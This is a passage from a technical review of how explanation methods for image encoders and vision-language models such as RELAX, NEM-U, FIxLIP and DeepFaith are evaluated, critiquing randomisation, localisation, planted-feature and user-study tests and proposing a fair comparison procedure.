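Here e is the trained network's importance map, ê is the random network's map, and p_b is the share of pixels whose importance falls into bin b of a histogram. They reason that a random network should give a more disordered map than a trained one, so q should be positive. For example, if the trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in a low bin and 10% in a high one, its entropy is 0.325. If the random network's map has half its pixels in each bin, its entropy is 0.693, and q is 1.13.

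This fixes the problem with noise, which is equally disordered with trained and random weights and so gets a q near zero. An edge detector gets exactly zero. But a histogram doesn't record where the highlighted pixels are. If the trained network's map highlights a face covering a tenth of the image, and the random network's map highlights a patch of sky of the same size, q is also zero, although the map has changed completely.

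Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of classifier and dataset. No method ranked best in all four, and guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients. Maps made of random numbers ranked lower than under the original test but still ranked above a few real methods in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably each test responds to small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is ideal. The entropy test scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but its scores were only 0.55 to 0.74. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat with the weights, so all ten methods pass the basic yes-or-no check.

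In the REPEAT paper, Wickstrøm and colleagues applied the entropy test to embeddings, but they tested the uncertainty maps, not the importance maps. The assumption that random networks give disordered maps is also less reliable for embeddings. If a random encoder behaves like a pixel comparison, its map of a black cat against a white wall might be as simple as a trained encoder's.

### Comparing maps with object outlines

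Localisation scores compare a map with an outline or box that people have drawn around an object. There are four common ones:

- The **pointing game** checks whether the pixel with the highest importance lies inside the outline. The score is the share of images where it does.
- **Top-k intersection** is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that lie inside, for a fixed k.
- **Relevance rank** is the same share with k set to the number of pixels in the outline.
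- **Relevance mass** is the importance inside the outline divided by the total importance.

In the four-region example, the animal's outline contains the face and body. The table gives scores for three maps of the original encoder, a correct map of a second encoder that relies mostly on grass, and a map that copies the outline.

| Map | Face | Body | Grass | Sky | Pointing game | Relevance rank | Relevance mass |
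|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.809 | 0.757 | Hit | 1 | 0.55 |
| RELAX minus the sky's value | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.052 | 0 | Hit | 1 | 0.88 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0 | Hit | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Correct map of the grass encoder | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Miss | 0 | 0.05 |
| Copy of the outline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Hit | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting a constant from the RELAX map raises its relevance mass from 0.55 to 0.88 without changing how the regions rank. Relevance mass is therefore a poor way to compare RELAX with methods that give irrelevant regions a value of zero.

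The correct map of the grass encoder scores close to zero, while a copy of the object's outline gets a perfect score for any encoder, even if the encoder is never run. These scores measure how well a map matches people's judgement of what matters in the picture. A low score can mean that the map is wrong or that the encoder uses the background, and comparing the map with the outline doesn't distinguish between the two.

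An embedding has no class to pick out one object, so when Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX, they merged all the labelled objects in a photograph into a single region. This makes hits easier, because if the objects cover 60% of a picture, a random pixel hits one of them 60% of the time.

### Planting the answer

We can judge a map's faithfulness by where it highlights if we know which part of the image the network uses, and one way to know is to train the network to use a particular part. Yona and Greenfeld divided classes into two groups, put a small photograph from each group side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first group. They chose the other photograph at random, so it carried no information about the answer. In their examples, both gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso. The same methods' maps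 for a network with random weights, and for one without this training, covered both photographs. We still can't be quite certain that the trained network uses only the espresso, because it might recognise the baboon in order to know which photograph to ignore.

An encoder without a task has no reason to ignore either photograph, so the target score has to single one out. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki and colleagues do this with captions. They combine four ImageNet photographs into one picture and use a caption that names one or more of the objects. They then assume that each object's word should have positive values with the patches of its own photograph and negative values with the other three. Their score, pointing game recognition, is the share of the table's total absolute value that fits this assumption:

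$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\sum_k \left(E^{+}_{\text{in},k} + E^{-}_{\text{out},k}\right)}{\sum_k \left(E_{\text{in},k} + E_{\text{out},k}\right)}$$

E_in,k is the sum of the absolute values between word k and its own photograph, and E_out,k is the same sum for the other photographs. A plus sign restricts a sum to positive values, and a minus sign restricts it to negative values. Suppose the picture shows a dog, a cat, a car and a boat, and the caption names the first two. If "dog" has the values 4, −1, 1 and 0 with the four photographs and "cat" has −2, 3, 0 and 1, the correct part is 4 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 10 out of 12, or 0.83.

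The results below are averages over 500 inputs for a CLIP model. Grad-ECLIP and Shapley values assign a number to each patch or word, while the other two methods assign one to each pair.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
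| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Single maps were bound to score badly with several objects. If a patch has the same positive value for all n words, that value can be right for only one of them, so a map with only positive values can't score above 1/n. These low scores don't show that the maps are wrong about each patch's total contribution.

Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random baseline, which matches the score of a table with only positive values. A table with random signs would score about 0.5, and one with the same negative value everywhere would score 0.75, because three quarters of the pairs are supposed to be negative. FIxLIP's score of 0.85 is therefore less impressive than the comparison with 0.25 suggests. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately would solve this problem.

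The planted answer is also partly a guess about the encoder, and Baniecki and colleagues call it "pseudo ground-truth". If CLIP associates the word "dog" with cats, a faithful table must show a positive value for that pair, which lowers its score. With FIxLIP and four objects, SigLIP 2 scored 0.89 and CLIP 0.85 at the same model size. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that SigLIP 2 "can be more faithfully explained", but its higher score may only mean that it is better at telling the objects apart.

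A planted answer is more reliable when someone has checked that the network uses it. One example is the white circle that a retrained transformer used as a shortcut for sunglasses. Researchers could do the same with an encoder by training it on images with an added logo, then checking whether removing the logo changes the embedding.

Even then, passing shows only that a method ranks the planted feature correctly. If a logo with the vector (0, 10) is added to the four-region image, the embedding becomes (4, 12). Hiding the logo lowers the cosine to 0.71, while hiding any other region leaves it above 0.97. Leave-one-out and RELAX both rank the logo first, so both pass, even though leave-one-out ranks the face second and RELAX ranks it last, below the sky. Planting weaker features would make the test harder and reveal more about the rest of the map.

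### Asking people

In the user study for RELAX, Wickstrøm and colleagues asked 13 participants to pick the map that best matched how they would explain the important content of the image. Of the 130 votes, 79 went to RELAX, 29 to U-RELAX, 21 to the three gradient methods together and 1 to a map of random noise. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered objects to maps that followed edges. Others disagreed with most of the maps for some images but still had to choose one.

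A person could answer the question without knowing that there was an encoder, so the votes are not evidence about faithfulness.

*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) tests a map by measuring how well people can recognise objects from it, instead of asking for their opinion. People see only the pixels that the map ranks highest, for a tenth of a second, and then choose which of two objects the image contained. The main experiment used 56 people, 40 images and maps from ConvNeXt, a network fine-tuned to classify the same ten kinds of object. With 5% of the pixels visible, people were still right 84% of the time. The correlation between their accuracy on each image with and without the mask was at least 0.40 at every level of masking.

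*MAPS* tests whether people can recognise objects from only the pixels that a network's map selects. If a network recognises dogs by the lawn around them, a faithful map would leave only lawn, and people would fail to recognise the dog. The paper's results are relevant to faithfulness only where the network itself classifies the masked images. That part is a form of insertion test, with the same problem of unnatural inputs, and it uses classifiers, not embeddings.

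Muzellec and colleagues also checked their approach on pairs of networks, using 12 explanation methods. When a method gave both networks similar maps, the networks also tended to have similar accuracy on the masked images it produced. For ResNet-50, the correlation across methods was 0.70. But two maps can be similar because neither depends much on the weights, as with guided backpropagation, so their similarity doesn't show that either is faithful.

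One of their results does help in interpreting localisation scores, because it indicates that an object's outline may not correctly show even what people use. When people saw only the object, they were right 93% of the time, but the correlation with their accuracies on the full images was only 0.38. With masks based on the small areas that had helped people most in earlier trials, accuracy was lower, at 83%, but the correlation was higher, at 0.56. Some of this difference may arise because nearly perfect accuracy leaves little variation to correlate.

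## Comparing explanation methods with one another

RELAX easily outperforms several gradient methods in the paper that introduced it, but it does worse than integrated gradients on a faithfulness test in the NEM-U paper. Both papers include a ResNet-50 trained with labels and use samples of 1,000 images, from PASCAL VOC for localisation and from ImageNet for faithfulness.

In the RELAX paper, Wickstrøm and colleagues compared RELAX and its filtered version, U-RELAX, with three gradient methods, each averaged over the coordinates of the embedding. The table gives, in per cent, relevance rank, which measures overlap with labelled objects, and monotonicity correlation, which measures agreement with the effect of altering pixels.

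| Method | Relevance rank, supervised | Relevance rank, SwAV | Monotonicity, supervised | Monotonicity, SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 46.8 | 40.9 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 42.6 | 40.9 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 46.8 | 40.9 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| RELAX | **56.4** | **52.4** | 18.3 | **21.3** |
| U-RELAX | 52.4 | 46.2 | **23.6** | 18.3 |

Møller and colleagues used different gradient methods and applied them to the dot product with the original embedding. Their results for the supervised ResNet-50 are on a scale from 0 to 1:

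| Method | Relevance rank | Relevance mass | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.555 | 0.537 | 0.400 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.567 | 0.569 | 0.512 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.568 | 0.571 | 0.505 |
| RELAX | **0.719** | 0.599 | 0.463 |
| U-RELAX | 0.666 | 0.679 | 0.441 |
| NEM-U | 0.691 | **0.823** | **0.568** |

RELAX comes first, third or fourth, depending on the column. RELAX led on relevance rank and NEM-U led on relevance mass, the two localisation measures, in all eight combinations of four encoders and two photo collections.

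Scores from the two papers aren't comparable, even for the same method. RELAX has a relevance rank of 0.564 in one and 0.719 in the other. The annotations are a likely reason. Møller and colleagues used boxes, which include some background around each object, while Wickstrøm and colleagues mention both boxes and outlines.

### Which network the test observes

The maps in the first table explain a ResNet-50, but the monotonicity scores come from AlexNet, a much older classifier. The test altered pixels according to their importance for the ResNet-50 and recorded the effect on AlexNet. A high score therefore shows that the two networks rely on similar pixels.

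If a second network responded only to grass, the RELAX map of the four-region encoder would have a monotonicity correlation of −0.26, even though it correctly ranks the face first. A map that highlighted only the grass would score 1, although it would be wrong about the encoder. The scores also can't be used to rank encoders. RELAX scores 21.3 for SwAV and 18.3 for the supervised encoder, but this may only mean that AlexNet has more in common with SwAV.

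SimCLR and SwAV encoders have no classifier, so it is convenient to use another model's. A linear classifier on the frozen embedding would have been better, because its output depends on the image only through the encoder.

When Møller and colleagues used the ResNet-50's own classifier, the order of RELAX and U-RELAX reversed. Filtering by variance had raised the supervised encoder's score with AlexNet but lowered it here, so there is little evidence that filtering makes this encoder's maps more faithful. The newer test isn't ideal either, since it treats a map of the whole embedding as an explanation of one class score.

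RELAX may score worse than integrated gradients because its maps are coarser. It draws its masks on a 7 by 7 grid, so pixels within an area about 32 pixels wide get nearly the same value. A smooth blob that fills the object gets a high relevance rank, but a map may need finer differences to score well on monotonicity. Blurring the integrated-gradients maps to the same resolution before scoring them would test this explanation.

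### Comparing rankings with sets

NEM-U gives most pixels outside its chosen set a value near zero, which raises its relevance mass. It orders the pixels within the set only weakly, which lowers its relevance rank. Møller and colleagues reported both scores because they knew of no localisation score that is fair to both kinds of explanation.

The same comparison included DINO's own attention maps, which require almost no extra computation. On VOC, their relevance mass was 0.687, between RELAX's 0.642 and NEM-U's 0.749. On COCO, their relevance rank was 0.669, higher than NEM-U's 0.638. A new method should at least score higher than a map the encoder already produces.

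Another way to check a set is to compare it with its complement, the part of the image it leaves out. The table gives cosine similarities with the original embedding on VOC. "Size" is the average value of the mask.

| Encoder | NEM-U size | NEM-U kept part | NEM-U discarded part | U-RELAX size | U-RELAX kept part | Random half of the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
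| DINO | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| SwAV | 0.23 | 0.90 | **0.95** | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SimCLR | 0.21 | 0.90 | **0.93** | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For SwAV and SimCLR, the part of the image that NEM-U's mask discards scores higher than the part it keeps, but it is also more than three times as large. Even the best mask of a given size can score lower than its complement. In the four-region example, the body is the best single region to keep, with a cosine of 0.949, but the other three regions together reach 0.990. NEM-U's mask should therefore be compared with other masks of the same size.

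U-RELAX allows an approximate comparison with NEM-U. For the supervised encoder, U-RELAX reaches a higher cosine similarity with a smaller mask, even though NEM-U is trained to combine high similarity with a small mask. For SwAV and SimCLR, NEM-U reaches a higher similarity with a mask of nearly the same size. But mask size is measured here by the average mask value, which can be misleading. U-RELAX keeps half of the pixels at its default threshold, so an average of 0.20 would mean that most of the kept pixels have low mask values.

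The random baseline is too weak to be very informative, because it removes individual pixels, and scattered holes may disturb an encoder more than one large hole. This may be why keeping a random half of the pixels reaches only 0.70 for the supervised encoder, while masks less than half that size reach about 0.9. A fairer baseline would keep a random area with the same size and smoothness as the mask.

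### Target scores and fill values

In the REPEAT paper, Wickstrøm and colleagues tested importance maps as well as uncertainty. They applied the gradient methods and Kernel SHAP to the dot product with the original embedding. The results below are on VOC for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained with labels. Complexity is the entropy of the map, and robustness is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Lower is better for both.

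| Method | Localisation, ResNet-50 | Localisation, ViT | Complexity, ResNet-50 | Robustness, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.62 | 0.47 | 10.44 | 0.73 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.29 | 0.44 | 10.09 | 1.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.86 | 0.47 | 10.02 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.55 | 10.29 | 0.52 |
| RELAX | 0.86 | 0.85 | 10.82 | 0.01 |
| REPEAT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 10.17 | 0.22 |

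Guided backpropagation matches RELAX on the ResNet-50. In the RELAX paper, where it was used to explain the average coordinate, it was almost 10 points behind RELAX on relevance rank. Changing the target score may have closed the gap, although the localisation measures also differ. On COCO, guided backpropagation scored slightly lower than RELAX, at 0.67 against 0.71.

This tie also shows that localisation is weak evidence of faithfulness. In the original weight-randomisation test, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same maps for trained and random networks.

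On the transformer, guided backpropagation and plain gradients have identical scores on all three measures. This is probably because guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLU layers, and this type of transformer uses a different activation function. If so, the two methods are equivalent on this encoder. Averaging the results over both encoders would hide the identical scores.

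The choice of fill value can also change how the methods rank. When Møller and colleagues trained NEM-U with noise instead of zeros, its relevance mass for the supervised encoder on VOC fell so far that NEM-U would rank last of their six methods instead of first. Its relevance rank fell from 0.691 to 0.568, level with GradientSHAP. For SwAV, the same change raised the relevance mass from 0.736 to 0.802. The results of a comparison with only one fill value therefore reflect that value as well as the methods.

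### Simple maps and stable maps

In the REPEAT paper's results, RELAX has the worst complexity and the best robustness. Both may arise because RELAX gives even irrelevant pixels high similarity scores. In the four-region example, subtracting the sky's value from every region leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the map's entropy from 1.38 to 0.97. A change of 0.01 in one region is 0.6% of the map's length as a vector before the subtraction and 3.6% afterwards. A constant added to every region therefore makes a map look both more complex and more stable.

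The published numbers fit this explanation. RELAX's complexity of 10.82 is essentially the maximum for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Møller and colleagues rescaled every map to between 0 and 1 before measuring complexity, and got 10.63 for a supervised ResNet-50 on the same photo collection.

Robustness also depends on how many samples a method uses. With AlexNet as the encoder, combining 30 maps instead of 10 improved REPEAT's robustness score from 0.21 to 0.12. Kernel SHAP's poor result could also reflect too few samples. Neither robustness nor simplicity tests faithfulness, since a map that is blank except for one bright pixel in a fixed position would be both simple and perfectly stable.

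### Tests that resemble a method's own objective

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* compares FIxLIP, which explains pairs of image patches and words, with single maps and with integrated Jacobians. One of its tests, the p-faithfulness correlation, measures how well an explanation predicts the similarity of masked inputs. FIxLIP is fitted to minimise the prediction error on masks from the same distribution. It scored higher at every setting than the other methods, which scored about 0.5. This confirms that the fitting works, but the other methods weren't designed for this task.

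It is more informative to use different mask densities for fitting and testing. Explanations fitted with 70% of patches and words visible and tested with 30% visible did much better than those fitted at 30% and tested at 70%. This is evidence for fitting on less damaged inputs, since the advantage carries over to inputs that the method didn't optimise for.

The other two tests rank the pair methods differently. In the pointing game with four photographs, integrated Jacobians beat every version of FIxLIP whenever the caption named two or more objects. FIxLIP was clearly better on insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that integrated Jacobians do badly there because they cover only pairs of a word and a patch. The pointing game scores only such pairs, so the omission doesn't lower their score in it.

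Even the best value of p for FIxLIP depends on the encoder. With four objects and a CLIP model that uses 32-pixel patches, p = 0.7 scored 0.85 and p = 0.5 scored 0.83. With 16-pixel patches, p = 0.7 scored 0.78 and p = 0.5 scored 0.81.

Baniecki and colleagues also used the pointing game to compare encoders:

| Encoder | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base, 32-pixel patches | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
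| SigLIP 2, base, 32-pixel patches | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| SigLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP 2, base, 16-pixel patches | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SigLIP, large, 16-pixel patches | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP 2, large, 16-pixel patches | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that smaller models are generally easier to explain faithfully. The SigLIP 2 results fit this, but the large SigLIP model scores at least as high as the base one in every column. The encoders were also tested on different inputs. The SigLIP models split "goldfish" and "ipod" into several tokens, so the researchers left out captions containing either word for these models. With four objects, this leaves only three of the ten combinations of classes.

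The insertion and deletion tests also use selected inputs. For each CLIP model, the researchers used the 1,000 COCO pairs with the highest similarity under that model. This allows a fair comparison of methods on a single model, but the results may not hold for poor matches, which users often want explained.

A 2026 comparison found that the ranking can also depend on caption length. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* changes FIxLIP so that grammatically related words form one unit. The words "saddle embolus", for example, appear and disappear together instead of as four fragments. Grouping raised the area between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79 for captions of fewer than ten words, but the ungrouped version scored slightly higher for captions of more than 30 words.

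The paper suggests that the ungrouped version follows the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs. But if the model responds to them, a faithful explanation should show it. The gain on short captions is also uncertain. The scores have spreads of 0.34 and 0.41, and the short-caption sample has 128 captions. If the spreads are standard deviations over that sample and the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.05.

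### Explainers trained on the tests

DeepFaith, by Guo and colleagues, uses faithfulness tests to train its explainer. For image classifiers, the training works as follows:

1. Fourteen existing methods make maps of each image.
2. The program removes near-duplicate maps and scores the others on ten faithfulness tests. It discards any map that falls below a threshold on any of the tests.
3. A transformer learns to imitate the remaining maps.
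4. The training gradually shifts to a second goal, which is to make the sums of importance values correlate with the effects of removing patches.

Guo and colleagues then compared DeepFaith with the same fourteen methods on the same ten tests, using images held out from training. The table gives average ranks on ImageNet. An average of 1 would mean first place on every test.

| Method | DeiT (transformer) | EfficientNet | ResNet-50 |
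|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | **4.4** | **4.4** | **3.3** |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4.9 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7.0 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| LIME | 10.7 | 6.6 | 8.5 |

DeepFaith has the best average rank for all three networks. Its results on held-out images show that it can produce high-scoring maps for new images. Because its training examples were selected using the same ten tests, the results don't show that its maps are more faithful in ways those tests don't measure.

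Some of the competing methods were weak. LIME and Kernel SHAP used only ten altered copies of each image, far too few to estimate separate values for the 196 patches of a standard transformer. Relevance propagation ranked second on both convolutional networks but near the bottom on the transformer, perhaps because it lacked suitable rules for attention.

Average ranks also hide the size of the scores. On DeiT, DeepFaith's monotonicity correlation was 0.884, but its faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed importance of many different sets of patches with the effect of removing them, was only 0.026. A method can therefore rank well while barely predicting the effect of removing those sets. Averaging also counts similar tests more than once, since four of the ten are correlations of this kind and the other six are based on removing or restoring patches in order.

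DeepFaith explains classifiers, but an explainer for embeddings could be trained in the same way. That explainer would then need to be evaluated with tests not used in its training, such as a planted feature or a different fill.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

These steps keep the main sources of disagreement apart:

1. **Use the same encoder and target score.** Apply every method to the same weights, image size and similarity. RELAX can average dot products instead of cosines, so it can share a target score with gradient methods. If a method only works with its own score, report that result separately.
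2. **Compare explanations of equal size.** Turn each ranking into sets that contain the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the pixels, with mask values of only 0 or 1. Compare a method that selects a single set with the other methods at that set's size. Blur fine maps and score them again to see whether resolution matters.
3. **Test with more than one fill value.** Use the same fills for all methods, including at least one that none of them used to make its maps.
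4. **Include strong baselines.** Use a smooth random map, the map of a different photograph and the encoder's own attention map, if it has one. The map of a different photograph shows how much a method gains simply because objects tend to be near the centre. Measure the complement too, and compare it with random areas of the same size as the complement.
5. **Run several kinds of test.** Report deletion and insertion separately, with the encoder's own embedding as the output. Add a test with a planted feature whose effect on the embedding you have confirmed. Report overlap with objects as a measure of plausibility. If a method optimises one of the tests, say so next to its score.
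6. **Calculate intervals over images.** Subtract one method's score from the other's for each image, then calculate

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

   where d̄ is the mean difference, s_d is its standard deviation and n is the number of images.
7. **Report the computing cost.** Give the number of forward and backward passes, the time per map and any training time. Compare methods at equal cost as well as at their usual settings, and tune their settings on separate images.

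The sixth step matters because the spreads in the RELAX paper come from three repeated runs and don't measure how the result would change with other photographs. The spread in localisation is 0.0 for plain gradients, which involve no randomness, so the runs must have used the same images.

On VOC with the supervised encoder, for example, RELAX scored 72.6% in the pointing game and U-RELAX scored 72.1%. With 1,000 images, the difference is 0.5 points, plus or minus 3.9 if the two results are treated as independent. But suppose RELAX alone hit an object in 30 images and U-RELAX alone in 25. A paired calculation then reduces the margin to 1.5 points, because images on which both methods hit or both missed no longer add noise. Even so, 1,000 images are too few to separate the two methods.

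Giving each method the same computing time can also change a comparison. In Møller and colleagues' timings, one RELAX map took 2.05 seconds and one integrated-gradients map took 0.07. In the time RELAX needs for one map, a user could average about 28 integrated-gradients maps of slightly altered copies of the image. None of these papers tested whether that average would outperform RELAX.
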